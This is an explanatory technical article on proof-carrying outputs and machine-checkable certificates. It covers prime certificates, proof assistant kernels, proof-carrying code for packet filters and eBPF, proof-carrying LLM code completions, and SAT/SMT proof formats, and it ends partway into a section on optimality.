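# Requiring AI systems to supply machine-checkable proofs with their outputs

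## What a proof-carrying output is

A proof-carrying output is a program, plan or answer that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated property. The producer of the output is called the prover and may be a person, a conventional program or an AI model. Whoever wants to use the output is called the consumer. The consumer runs a small program, the checker, on the output and its proof, and uses the output only if the checker accepts. The consumer does not need to know how the prover works or how it produced the output. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this arrangement for machine code in 1996 as proof-carrying code, and mathematicians now use it too. In November 2026, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in machine-readable form. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people confirmed the proof by running a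 checker that Breitner had helped to create shortly before.

The specification is a formal statement of the property, and it must be written in a language that leaves nothing to interpretation. For a sorting program it would have two parts: the output list is in order, and it contains exactly the items of the input list. If the author forgets the second part, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The certificate is the data that the prover sends with the output. It can be a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, or any other data that lets the checker confirm that the output meets the specification.

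A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. It is complete for a given kind of claim if every true claim of that kind has a certificate that it accepts. An unsound checker can let a bad output through, while an incomplete one can only make the consumer reject some good outputs. A rejection doesn't show that the claim is false, since the prover may have failed to find a valid certificate. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee that the output has the intended property. It consists of the specification, the checker, and the compiler and hardware used to build and run the checker, but not the prover.

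A proof-carrying output involves four kinds of work: finding the output, finding a certificate for it, checking the certificate, and writing and reading the specification. The prover does the first two, and finding the certificate can be trivial or far harder than finding the output. The consumer checks the certificate, so the scheme is practical only where checking takes little work. The consumer also writes the specification, or at least reads it closely enough to be sure that it expresses what they want. A consumer who accepts the prover's specification unread learns only that the output has some property the prover chose.

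### An example: composite and prime numbers

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society about 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number that Marin Mersenne had believed to be prime. According to *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975), Cole calculated the number without speaking, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same result. This took a few minutes, whereas finding the two factors had taken "three years of Sundays".

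The claim here is that a number is composite, the certificate is a pair of factors, and the checker does one multiplication. The check is sound because a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is composite, and complete because every composite number is such a product.

Certifying that a number is prime takes more thought. Trying every possible divisor would take far too long for a number of several hundred digits, so Pratt's certificate uses a fact about remainders. Suppose x^(p − 1) is the first of the powers x, x², x³, … to leave remainder 1 when divided by p. Then the powers of x leave p − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with p. Those remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to p − 1, so p has no divisors except 1 and itself.

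The checker does not have to try every power to confirm that p − 1 is the first. It confirms that x to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1, and that x to the power (p − 1)/q does not, for each prime factor q of p − 1. If some smaller power left remainder 1, one of these tests would expose it. The prover supplies x and the prime factors, along with a certificate of the same kind for each of those factors, and so on down to 2, which the checker accepts outright. For 47 the whole certificate comes to four rows:

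| Prime p | Base x | p − 1 | Remainder that must be 1 | Remainders that must not be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 2 × 23 | 5⁴⁶ → 1 | 5²³ → 46, 5² → 25 |
| 23 | 5 | 2 × 11 | 5²² → 1 | 5¹¹ → 22, 5² → 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 × 5 | 2¹⁰ → 1 | 2⁵ → 10, 2² → 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 × 2 | 2⁴ → 1 | 2² → 4 |

The lower rows are necessary for soundness. Suppose a prover claims that 85 is prime, offers the base 4, and gives 6 × 14 as the prime factorization of 84. 4⁸⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 85, while 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ both leave 16. A checker that trusted the factorization would therefore accept the claim, although 85 is 5 × 17. A checker that also required certificates for 6 and 14 would reject it, because neither number has one.

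Pratt proved that the system is sound and complete and that a prime p needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines of proof. A 300-digit prime therefore needs at most about 4,000 lines, each quick to check. In *A Formalization of Pratt's Primality Certificates*, Wimmer and Noschinski (2025) later proved soundness and completeness as separate machine-checked theorems. They also proved a bound on the certificate's size and provided an executable checker.

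Primes also show why the cost of finding the output and the cost of finding the certificate are different things. Randomised tests quickly find large numbers that are almost certainly prime. To write Pratt's certificate for one of them, the prover has to factor p − 1, which for a large p can be out of reach. (Since 2002 there has been a reasonably fast method of settling primality with no certificate at all, but in practice it is slower than checking one of Pratt's.)

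### When a claim is easier to certify than its negation

"This number is composite" and its negation, "this number is prime," both have short certificates, though the certificate for primes required a theorem. For many other pairs of claims, only one side has a known short certificate. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other. If such a group exists, a list of the 300 names certifies it, and a checker has to look up 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, nobody knows a general way to certify its absence that is much shorter than a search through the possible groups.

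Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by differences of this kind. A computation counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and a certificate counts as short if its length is limited in the same way.

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer fast.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can confirm fast. "Does this network contain a group of mutual friends of a given size?" is one.
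- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this number prime?" belongs here because a pair of factors certifies a "no", and Pratt's certificates place it in NP as well.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a limited amount of memory, again a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. It includes the other three classes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, where a written-out strategy needs a reply to every line of play and can be enormously longer than the rules.

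Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP are both open problems, and most researchers expect the answer to each to be no. If NP and coNP differ, then for some kinds of claim, including the claim that no group of friends of a given size exists, no system of certificates can be at once sound, complete, short and fast to check, however capable the prover. But these statements are about the worst case as questions grow, and Computational Complexity points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with software that does well on the problems people care about.

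### Proof assistants and their kernels

Most properties that a consumer would want of a program or a plan cannot be checked by arithmetic on a few numbers. For these, the certificate is usually a formal proof written in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A proof assistant contains complicated machinery for finding proofs and a small core, the kernel, that checks every inference. According to the Rocq manual, users work with commands called tactics, which gradually build an object called a proof term, and the kernel then checks that the term proves the theorem as stated. A faulty tactic may produce a proof that the kernel rejects, wasting the user's time, but it cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. A kernel can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) notes that one checker for the Metamath system, which can handle proofs from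 all of mainstream mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python.

Checking a formal proof generally takes much less work than finding one. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-generated formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one checker checks all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library of nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

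Reading specifications has not become easier in the same way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, contains a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be noticed quickly, because no one could prove the statement. A misstatement that happened to be true would be worse, since a prover could prove it and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

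Two lines are easy to read, but specifications are often much longer. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. One Lean version of the statement, without a proof, relies on over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. An AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

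In the Lean reference manual's procedure for high-risk cases, where the prover might be malicious, the consumer writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator builds the prover's submission inside a sandbox, which isolates hostile code from the rest of the machine. It then exports the finished proof, replays it in the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the consumer wrote. According to the manual, this check is meaningful only if the statement is correct and the sandbox is safe, so both belong to the trusted base.

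### Signatures and proofs of inference

Other kinds of evidence can accompany an output without showing that it is correct. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved the output and that nobody has changed it since. A consumer who installs signed software relies on the signer's competence and honesty.

A proof of inference shows which model computed an answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who queries a large model in the cloud and cannot tell whether the provider ran the intended model or substituted another. A full cryptographic proof can settle this, but takes around 15 minutes to produce for a model with 13 billion parameters. The paper proposes a faster method, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of the computation, so that it cannot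 alter them later, and the customer checks a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. A watermark supports an even weaker conclusion, that some AI model generated the content.

If Mersenne had signed a statement that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, the signature could be valid even though the number is composite. If a language model gave the same answer today, a proof of inference could establish that this model gave it, but the answer would still be wrong. Cole's factors prove that the number is composite, whoever supplies them and for whatever reason. This property drew AI safety researchers to the idea. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can validate a proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that produced it.

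## How proof-carrying code works

The first programs to carry proofs were packet filters, short routines that decide whether an application should receive each packet arriving from a network. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system's kernel, the privileged core that controls memory and devices (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), but a faulty or hostile filter could do great damage there. Existing safeguards either interpreted filters written in a restricted language or added checks to their memory accesses, and both slowed the handling of every packet. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the kernel check a proof once, when it loads the filter. After that, the filter runs as ordinary machine code with no added checks.

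### From a safety policy to a proof

The consumer, here the operating-system kernel, first publishes a safety policy. It has three parts:

- a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the filter;
- a verification-condition generator, a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth implies that the program is safe;
- a set of proof rules for logic and machine arithmetic.

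The policy for packet filters lets a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All jumps must go forward, which guarantees that the filter finishes. When the kernel calls the filter, register r1 holds the packet's address, r2 its length and r3 the address of the scratch area. The filters load eight bytes at a time, from addresses divisible by 8. Slightly simplified, the main clauses of the precondition are:

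- r2 ≥ 64, because no Ethernet packet is shorter than 64 bytes;
- for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then readable(r1 + i);
- for every j, if 0 ≤ j < 16 and j is a multiple of 8, then writable(r3 + j).

The generator works from the last instruction to the first. A load adds the condition that its address is readable, and a store adds the condition that its address is writable. For an arithmetic instruction, the generator substitutes the calculated expression for the destination register in the conditions from later instructions, and adds no new condition. A branch produces two implications: if the test succeeds, the conditions on one path must hold, and if it fails, the conditions on the other path must hold. The verification condition is the statement that, for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies all the collected conditions. Necula and Lee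 proved that a program whose verification condition has a proof never makes a forbidden access.

One of their filters accepts TCP packets addressed to a chosen port, and it loads the eight bytes that start at offset 8 of the packet. This load contributes the condition readable(r1 + 8), which takes four steps to prove:

1. r2 ≥ 64, by the precondition.
2. 8 < r2, from step 1, since 8 is less than 64.
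3. 8 is at least 0 and is a multiple of 8, by arithmetic.
4. readable(r1 + 8), by the second clause of the precondition with i = 8, using steps 2 and 3.

The load of the port number is harder to prove safe. Its offset is four times the header length plus 16, and the header length is a four-bit number that the sender sets in the packet. The offset can therefore be as high as 76, beyond the end of a 64-byte packet, so the precondition alone is not enough to prove this second load safe. The filter can solve this by first comparing the offset with r2 and rejecting the packet if the offset is too large. The branch rule then adds "offset < r2" as an assumption on the path that leads to the load, and the rest of the proof is much the same as before. The filter needs only this one check, so it can omit others that could never fail.

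Necula and Lee used a simple theorem prover of their own, which took 5 to 10 seconds per filter. When it could not finish a proof, the programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic, which the prover saved for later sessions.

### Checking the proof

The kernel receives a file containing the machine code and an encoded proof. It regenerates the verification condition from that code instead of accepting one from the prover, then confirms that the proof establishes exactly that condition.

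Necula and Lee reduced this last step to type checking, in which a compiler confirms, for example, that a function that takes a number is not given text. They wrote proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small formal language in which every formula P has a corresponding type, "proof of P". Each proof rule is a function with its own type. The rule for "and", for instance, takes a proof of P and a proof of R and returns a proof of "P and R". A complete proof is one nested expression, and the kernel accepts it if its type is "proof of the verification condition". The checker took about five pages of C code. Necula (1997) points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the same checker works for other logics, because a new logic needs only a new list of typed rules.

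This procedure also deals with tampering without cryptography. Suppose an attacker changes the offset in the first load from 8 to 4. The kernel now generates the condition readable(r1 + 4), which the enclosed proof does not establish. The attacker cannot write a valid proof of it, because 4 is not a multiple of 8, so the policy does not permit a read there. If the attacker changes the offset to 16 instead, the old proof also fails, but the attacker can write a new one, because offset 16 lies inside every packet. The kernel would accept the file with the new proof, and the load would be safe.

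The attacker could also leave the loads alone and change the value that the filter returns. The verification condition does not depend on that value, so the old proof still passes. The altered filter may select the wrong packets, but it still cannot access memory that the policy protects. Preventing wrong selections would require a policy that defines which packets the filter should select.

A generator that works backwards through a loop would never reach the start, so the prover has to supply an invariant for each loop, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in it. Necula's example is an assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The verification condition requires that the invariant holds on entry to the loop, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition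 when the loop ends. The prover is untrusted, but a wrong invariant does no harm because the proof will fail.

Finding invariants was the main obstacle to automatic proof. Necula and Lee wrote one by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of a packet header. The resulting file was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the operating system's kernel.

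### Measurements

Necula and Lee tested four filters, all without loops, on a 175 MHz workstation:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Whole file (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory used in checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
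| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. To compare running times, Necula and Lee replayed 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. Their filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalents in the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets a restricted language and checks memory accesses as it runs. Their filters were also about twice as fast as filters written in the safe subset of the programming language Modula-3, and about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, a technique that inserts checks into machine code.

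The last comparison is the fairest measure of what a proof saves, because Necula and Lee made the fault-isolated filters by adding checks to the same hand-written assembly code. The other two also reflect the difference between hand-tuned code and an interpreter or compiler. Even the 25% comparison is inexact, because the fault-isolated filters followed a looser rule that let them read anywhere in the 2,048-byte block containing the packet.

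Checking a proof takes time at the start, so the faster code saves time overall only after it has run for a while. The TCP filter made up the delay after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the thousand or so packets per second on that network, this took between about one second and half a minute.

### Smaller certificates and a smaller trusted base

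Packet filters are tiny, and Necula doubted that proving finished machine code safe would scale to programs of realistic size. He proposed certifying compilers, which would start from a source program in a safe language and transform the proof of its safety along with the code. Proof size was another concern, because a proof can in principle grow exponentially with the program, especially where there are many branches in a row.

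In *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (2001), Necula and Shree Rahul replaced the written-out proof with a string of bits. Their checker searches for a proof, and when more than one rule could apply, it reads the next bits to choose which one to try. When only one rule fits, it needs no bits. A wrong bit can make the search fail but cannot make the checker apply an invalid rule. For proofs of type safety for machine code compiled from Java, the strings averaged 12% of the size of the code, about a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs.

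Typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett and colleagues introduced in 1998, uses type annotations as the certificate. The compiler labels each block of assembly code with the types of value that the registers must hold on entry. The checker tracks these types through the block, one instruction at a time, and confirms at every jump that they match the destination's label. The labels serve as invariants, and because the compiler already knows the types in the source program, nobody has to search for a proof. However, such a certificate can express only what the type system can.

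Java virtual machines check certificates of this kind whenever they load code from an untrusted source. Java compilers produce bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine with a stack, and the virtual machine must make sure that no instruction treats, say, a number as a memory address. Early virtual machines worked out the types themselves. Since several jumps can lead to the same instruction, they had to revisit parts of the code until the types stopped changing. Java 6 introduced a table called a stack map, in which the compiler records the types on the stack and in the local variables at each jump target. The virtual machine can then check the code in a single pass, and it rejects code whose table is wrong. But as Necula and Lee noted, these types cannot express that an array index is within bounds, so the virtual machine still has to check that while the program runs.

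None of these methods removes the need to trust the proof rules. Necula acknowledged that he had chosen the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. Such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, one rule in the 1996 system is that adding a number and then subtracting it gives back the original value. On a 64-bit machine this holds only if the original value fits in a register, so the rule would be unsound without that condition.

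Andrew Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) reduced the trusted base by starting from fewer assumptions. The consumer writes down, in a standard logic, what each machine instruction does and what it means for a program to be safe. The prover must then derive safety from those definitions and the ordinary axioms of logic and arithmetic. The prover also has to prove the typing rules as theorems, and the consumer no longer has to trust the verification-condition generator, which can be large. Appel put the one in a system for compiled Java at 23,000 lines of C. He and colleagues later built a foundational system whose whole trusted base, including the checker and the description of the machine, came to less than 2,700 lines. This approach makes more work for the prover, who has to justify every rule from first principles.

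### Proofs for the Linux kernel

BPF, the slow interpreter in the 1996 comparison, has a successor called eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and other tasks. A kernel component called the verifier analyses each program before it runs and rejects any it cannot show to be safe. In practice it rejects many safe programs, because it tracks a range of possible values for each register but not how the values in different registers are related.

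*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two traces in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position n and writes at most 800 − n bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. The verifier bounds the starting position and the length separately, each between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

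Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed to deal with such cases by letting software outside the kernel supply a proof. The design, called BCF (eBPF Certificate Framework), works as follows:

1. When a safety check fails, the verifier traces back through the program to find the instructions that affect the values in question.
2. It goes through those instructions again, this time recording exact formulas instead of ranges.
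3. It builds a formula stating that execution reaches this point and the safety check fails. In the example, this is 0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800.
4. It sends the formula out of the kernel to cvc5, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true.
5. If nothing can make the formula true, the solver returns a proof of this. The kernel checks the proof and resumes its analysis with the new information.

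The proof for the buffer example has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Most steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest show that n + (800 − n) equals 800, so the failed check would require 800 to be greater than 800, a contradiction. Each step applies one of 50 rules, and the checker goes through the steps in order. Proofs of simple facts can be much longer. In another example from Sun, a value can only be 0 or −134, and the solver must show that a branch requiring it to be −136 is impossible. That proof has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long.

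The division of labour is the same as in 1996. Sun puts SMT solvers at more than 500,000 lines of code and the checker in the kernel at about 5,000. Unlike in 1996, the kernel requires a proof only where its own analysis has failed, so most of a program needs none. With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs (79%) that it had previously rejected. Sun explained in a reply to a kernel maintainer (2025) that the 512 were left from 1,588 program files after removing those that put the verifier through the same analysis. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB. The largest took up to three seconds to check, but Cai and colleagues measured about 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of proofs.

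Sun posted the code as a request for comments, and Cai and colleagues ran their tests on a version of Linux to which they had added his patches, so BCF is more a working proposal than a feature of Linux. Cai and colleagues also found 13 bugs in BCF's checker and wrote a replacement, Keel, that comes with a machine-checked proof of soundness. Claude and Gemini helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. Keel follows the foundational approach by removing both the proof rules and the checker's C code from the trusted base. The trusted base still includes the verifier that builds the formula, the formal description of machine arithmetic and the C compiler. Cai and colleagues also proved that Keel's running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input. Without such a limit, an attacker could stall the kernel with a small certificate that took an enormous amount of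 computation to reject.

Other designs for eBPF divide the work differently. In Proof-Carrying BPF, also from Cai and Nagarakatte, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and packs the proofs into the program file, which is closer to the original scheme. In *VEP* (2025), programmers annotate their source code, and tools outside the kernel carry the annotations and proofs down to the bytecode for a small checker to examine. An earlier project, ExoBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large. A proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would limit proof size with a restricted certificate language, which allows only a fixed set of reasoning steps and limits the work of checking. Its designers say a preliminary prototype can handle a useful subset of programs.

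### Code written by language models

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, applied the idea to language models that complete programmers' code. The model runs on a provider's server, which has plenty of computing power, while the user's machine has little. They proposed "proof-carrying code completions," in which the server must deliver each completion with a proof that it satisfies a safety property, and the user's machine checks the proof.

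Few programmers can write formal specifications, so the user only picks a property, such as "no file path contains the pattern '..'", from a list. The system assumes that generated code can affect files only through a fixed set of functions for opening, reading, writing and so on. It attaches preconditions to these functions that together guarantee the chosen property, and a proof must show that every call in the generated code meets them. The language model writes in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If verification fails, the system returns the error messages to the model, which has up to five attempts.

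In one test of this approach, GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to append a file name to the path of a user's documents folder. Asked for ordinary Python, GPT-4 wrote a function that would accept a name such as "../../etc/passwd", which leads out of the folder to a sensitive system file. With the safety properties in place, GPT-4's first attempt in Dafny passed verification and cost about 11 cents.

However, GPT-4 gave the verified function its own preconditions, including one that the file name contains no dangerous pattern, and the function does not check the name. The proof therefore shows that the function is safe if its caller has already ruled out such names, so whoever writes the calling code must do that check. Preconditions that contradict each other make a proof worthless, because no call can meet them all and the function trivially satisfies every safety property. Kamran and colleagues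 tested for this by adding a false statement to the function and seeing whether Dafny would accept it.

The prototype also differs from Necula and Lee's system in two ways that matter for trust. The authors translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand, and the user's machine runs the full Dafny verifier, which searches for much of the proof itself. The user therefore has to trust a large program and supply some of the computation needed to find the proof. To get the full benefit of the 1996 design, the server would have to send a finished proof that a small checker could confirm.

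## How solvers certify their answers

The Dafny verifier and the eBPF design that uses cvc5 both give an SMT solver a formula that describes a violation of the specification. SAT solvers do similar work on formulas whose variables can only be true or false.

If a violation is possible, the solver returns an assignment of values to all the variables, which anyone can check by substituting the values into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no assignment to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that security analyses depend on "unsatisfiable" answers, for example to conclude that no attack path exists.

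Claims of optimality have the same problem. A consumer can easily check that a delivery schedule works and costs £900, but the schedule itself does not show whether a cheaper one exists. Such claims are sometimes wrong. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes an experiment in which certificates exposed nine false claims of optimality by Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and four wrong results from Exact SCIP, a solver designed to avoid rounding errors.

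*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) proposes that every algorithm supply a certificate with its output. Suppose an algorithm has to divide the guests at a party into two groups so that no two people in the same group know each other. If this is possible, the two guest lists are the certificate. If it is impossible, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom knows the next. In a ring of five, neighbours must go in different groups, so the first, third and fifth guests all end up in the same group, but the fifth knows the first. A theorem guarantees that such a ring exists whenever the division is impossible, so both answers have short certificates.

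No comparable theorem is known for unsatisfiable formulas in general. SAT solvers instead record the reasoning that led to the answer.

### Clausal proofs

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses. A clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. This formula has four clauses:

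1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Two variables have only four possible assignments, and each violates one of the clauses. With 300 variables, there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe. A clausal proof avoids listing them by adding new clauses one at a time until it reaches the empty clause, which has no literals, so no assignment can satisfy it.

The checker tests each new clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP). It supposes that every literal in the new clause is false, then looks for an existing clause in which all literals but one are false. The remaining literal must be true, which may force the value of a literal in another clause, and so on. If the checker reaches a clause whose literals are all false, the supposition was impossible. The new clause therefore follows from the existing ones, and the checker adds it to the list. Philipp refutes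 the formula above in two steps:

- **Clause 5: x.** The checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false. So x must be true.
- **Clause 6: the empty clause.** This clause has no literals, so the checker supposes nothing. Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true. Both literals of clause 4 are now false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

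The checker would have rejected the empty clause as the first step of the proof. Each original clause has two literals, so none of them forces a value until the checker assumes a value for some variable. Clause 5 forces a value without any assumption, and the solver has to find such clauses.

The check also catches false claims. If clause 4 were removed, setting x and y to true would satisfy the formula. Clause 5 would still pass, but in the last step the checker would set x and y to true, find no violated clause, and reject the proof.

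Solvers produce suitable clauses during their normal work. A modern SAT solver guesses the values of some variables and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it learns a clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) states that these learned clauses pass the RUP test, as do almost all the clauses that the solver CaDiCaL produces with its standard settings. The solver can therefore write a proof by printing each clause as it learns it. It also records which clauses it deletes, so the checker can save memory by deleting them too. Deletions need no check, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

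Some techniques add clauses that do not follow from the formula but keep it satisfiable if it already was. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for "x and y". A more general test, resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT), covers these additions.

### DRAT and LRAT

DRAT, for years the standard proof format, contains only the added and deleted clauses. LRAT also gives each clause a number and lists the earlier clauses that the checker needs. If 1 stands for x, 2 for y and 0 marks the end of a list, the two steps above look like this:

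| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add x | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
| Add the empty clause | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

The first LRAT line adds clause 5, which contains the literal x, and lists the clauses the checker should use, 1 and 2, in that order. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4.

With a DRAT proof, the checker itself has to find the earlier clauses that justify each new one. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) note in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* that testing a single new clause can take thousands of propagations. To do this quickly, a DRAT checker needs much the same data structures as a solver. An LRAT proof lists the clauses needed, and the checker goes through them in order, confirming that each one forces a literal until the last is violated. Because an LRAT checker does no searching, it is simple enough to verify in a proof assistant.

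Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced LRAT and built two verified checkers for it, one in Coq (now Rocq) and one in the proof assistant ACL2. Their solvers still wrote DRAT, and a separate, untrusted program found and added the missing clause numbers. On a proof with 68,667 added clauses, the ACL2 checker took less than 9 seconds and the Coq checker about eight and a half minutes.

The intermediate program repeated work that the solver had already done. When a solver learns a clause, it has just traced a contradiction back through the clauses that caused it, so it can record their numbers with little extra work. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, modified CaDiCaL to do this and tested it on 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition. Writing LRAT made the solver about 5% slower than writing DRAT. But writing and checking an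 LRAT proof added 30% to the solving time on average, compared with 180% when the proof was first written in DRAT.

Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* reduced the overhead further with a faster verified checker that runs alongside the solver. On 151 problems from the same competition, the checker used about 6% as much computing time as CaDiCaL, and certification as a whole added 10% to the elapsed time. The checker was also slightly faster than the best unverified checker in the comparison.

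Turning a certificate into a theorem that other formal proofs can use takes more computing time than just checking it. Szeider (2026) did this for a 276 MB certificate in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* and needed about 15 times as much computing time as Lammich's checker.

The SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track to write proofs of unsatisfiability. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) write in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that most of these proofs are manageable in size, though the largest are approaching a terabyte.

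### Certificates for SMT solvers

An SMT solver treats each basic statement, such as "n > 5", as a variable that is true or false, and a SAT solver works on the resulting clauses. The SAT solver may propose that n > 5 and n < 3 are both true. An arithmetic component then adds the clause "not n > 5, or not n < 3", known as a theory lemma. RUP cannot confirm this clause, because its truth depends on what the statements mean, so the certificate has to justify it separately.

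A solver can prove that linear inequalities contradict each other by supplying a list of multipliers. Suppose it reports that a + 2b ≤ 3, a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 1 cannot all be true, and supplies the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. The checker adds the second inequality to twice the third and gets a + 2b ≥ 4, which contradicts the first. Suitable multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities over the real numbers contradict each other. If the variables must be whole numbers, the proof may also need rounding steps.

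If the formula contains a statement about all values, such as "f(n) ≥ 0 for every n", the certificate lists the values the solver substituted for n. The checker can then confirm that f(7) ≥ 0, for example, is an instance of the general statement.

Solvers also rewrite formulas before and during the search. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of cvc5, which ignores the order and grouping of factors, so that (a × b) × c and b × (c × a) become the same term. Rewriting helps the solver, but the certificate has to connect each rewritten term to the original, because otherwise the certificate might refute a formula that the consumer never submitted.

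Rules that are safe for SAT can fail for SMT. Suppose a formula contains only the clause n < 3. The RAT rule would let the solver add n > 5, because no clause contains its negation. This would be harmless if the two statements were unrelated variables, but in arithmetic they can't both be true, so the addition makes a satisfiable formula contradictory. Philipp's certificate format for SMT therefore excludes RAT.

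A checker for SMT proofs therefore has to handle many more rules. *Lean-SMT* (2025), a tool that reconstructs cvc5's proofs in Lean, supports around 200 of the more than 662 rules in cvc5's proof format. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, warn that proof systems for SMT become so complex that it is hard even to tell whether their rules are consistent. An LRAT checker can be small because nearly all the reasoning it checks is of one kind, which is not true of an SMT checker.

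Checking can still be fast enough to be practical. Philipp used AI-written checkers to certify all 3,726 queries that the program verifier Verus sent to the SMT solver Z3 for 20 pieces of software, and to check the last stage of translating the programs into queries. In total, this took about as long as Verus's original run, though it took seven times as long for one piece of software.

### Certifying that an answer is optimal

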